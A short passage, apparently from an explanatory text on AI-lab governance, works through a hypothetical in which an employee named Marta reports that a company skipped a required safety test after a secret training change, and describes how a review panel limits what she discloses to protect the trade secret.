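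Finally, suppose the framework requires a new test only after a major change in training, and the change was a secret method that competitors would want. Marta has to mention the change to show that the company broke its rule, but she can call it "a major change in training" without describing it, and the panel can confirm that it was large enough to require the test. The panel could approve one further detail only if the company then publicly denied that anything important had changed, and it would have to be the least revealing detail that would show the denial to be false.
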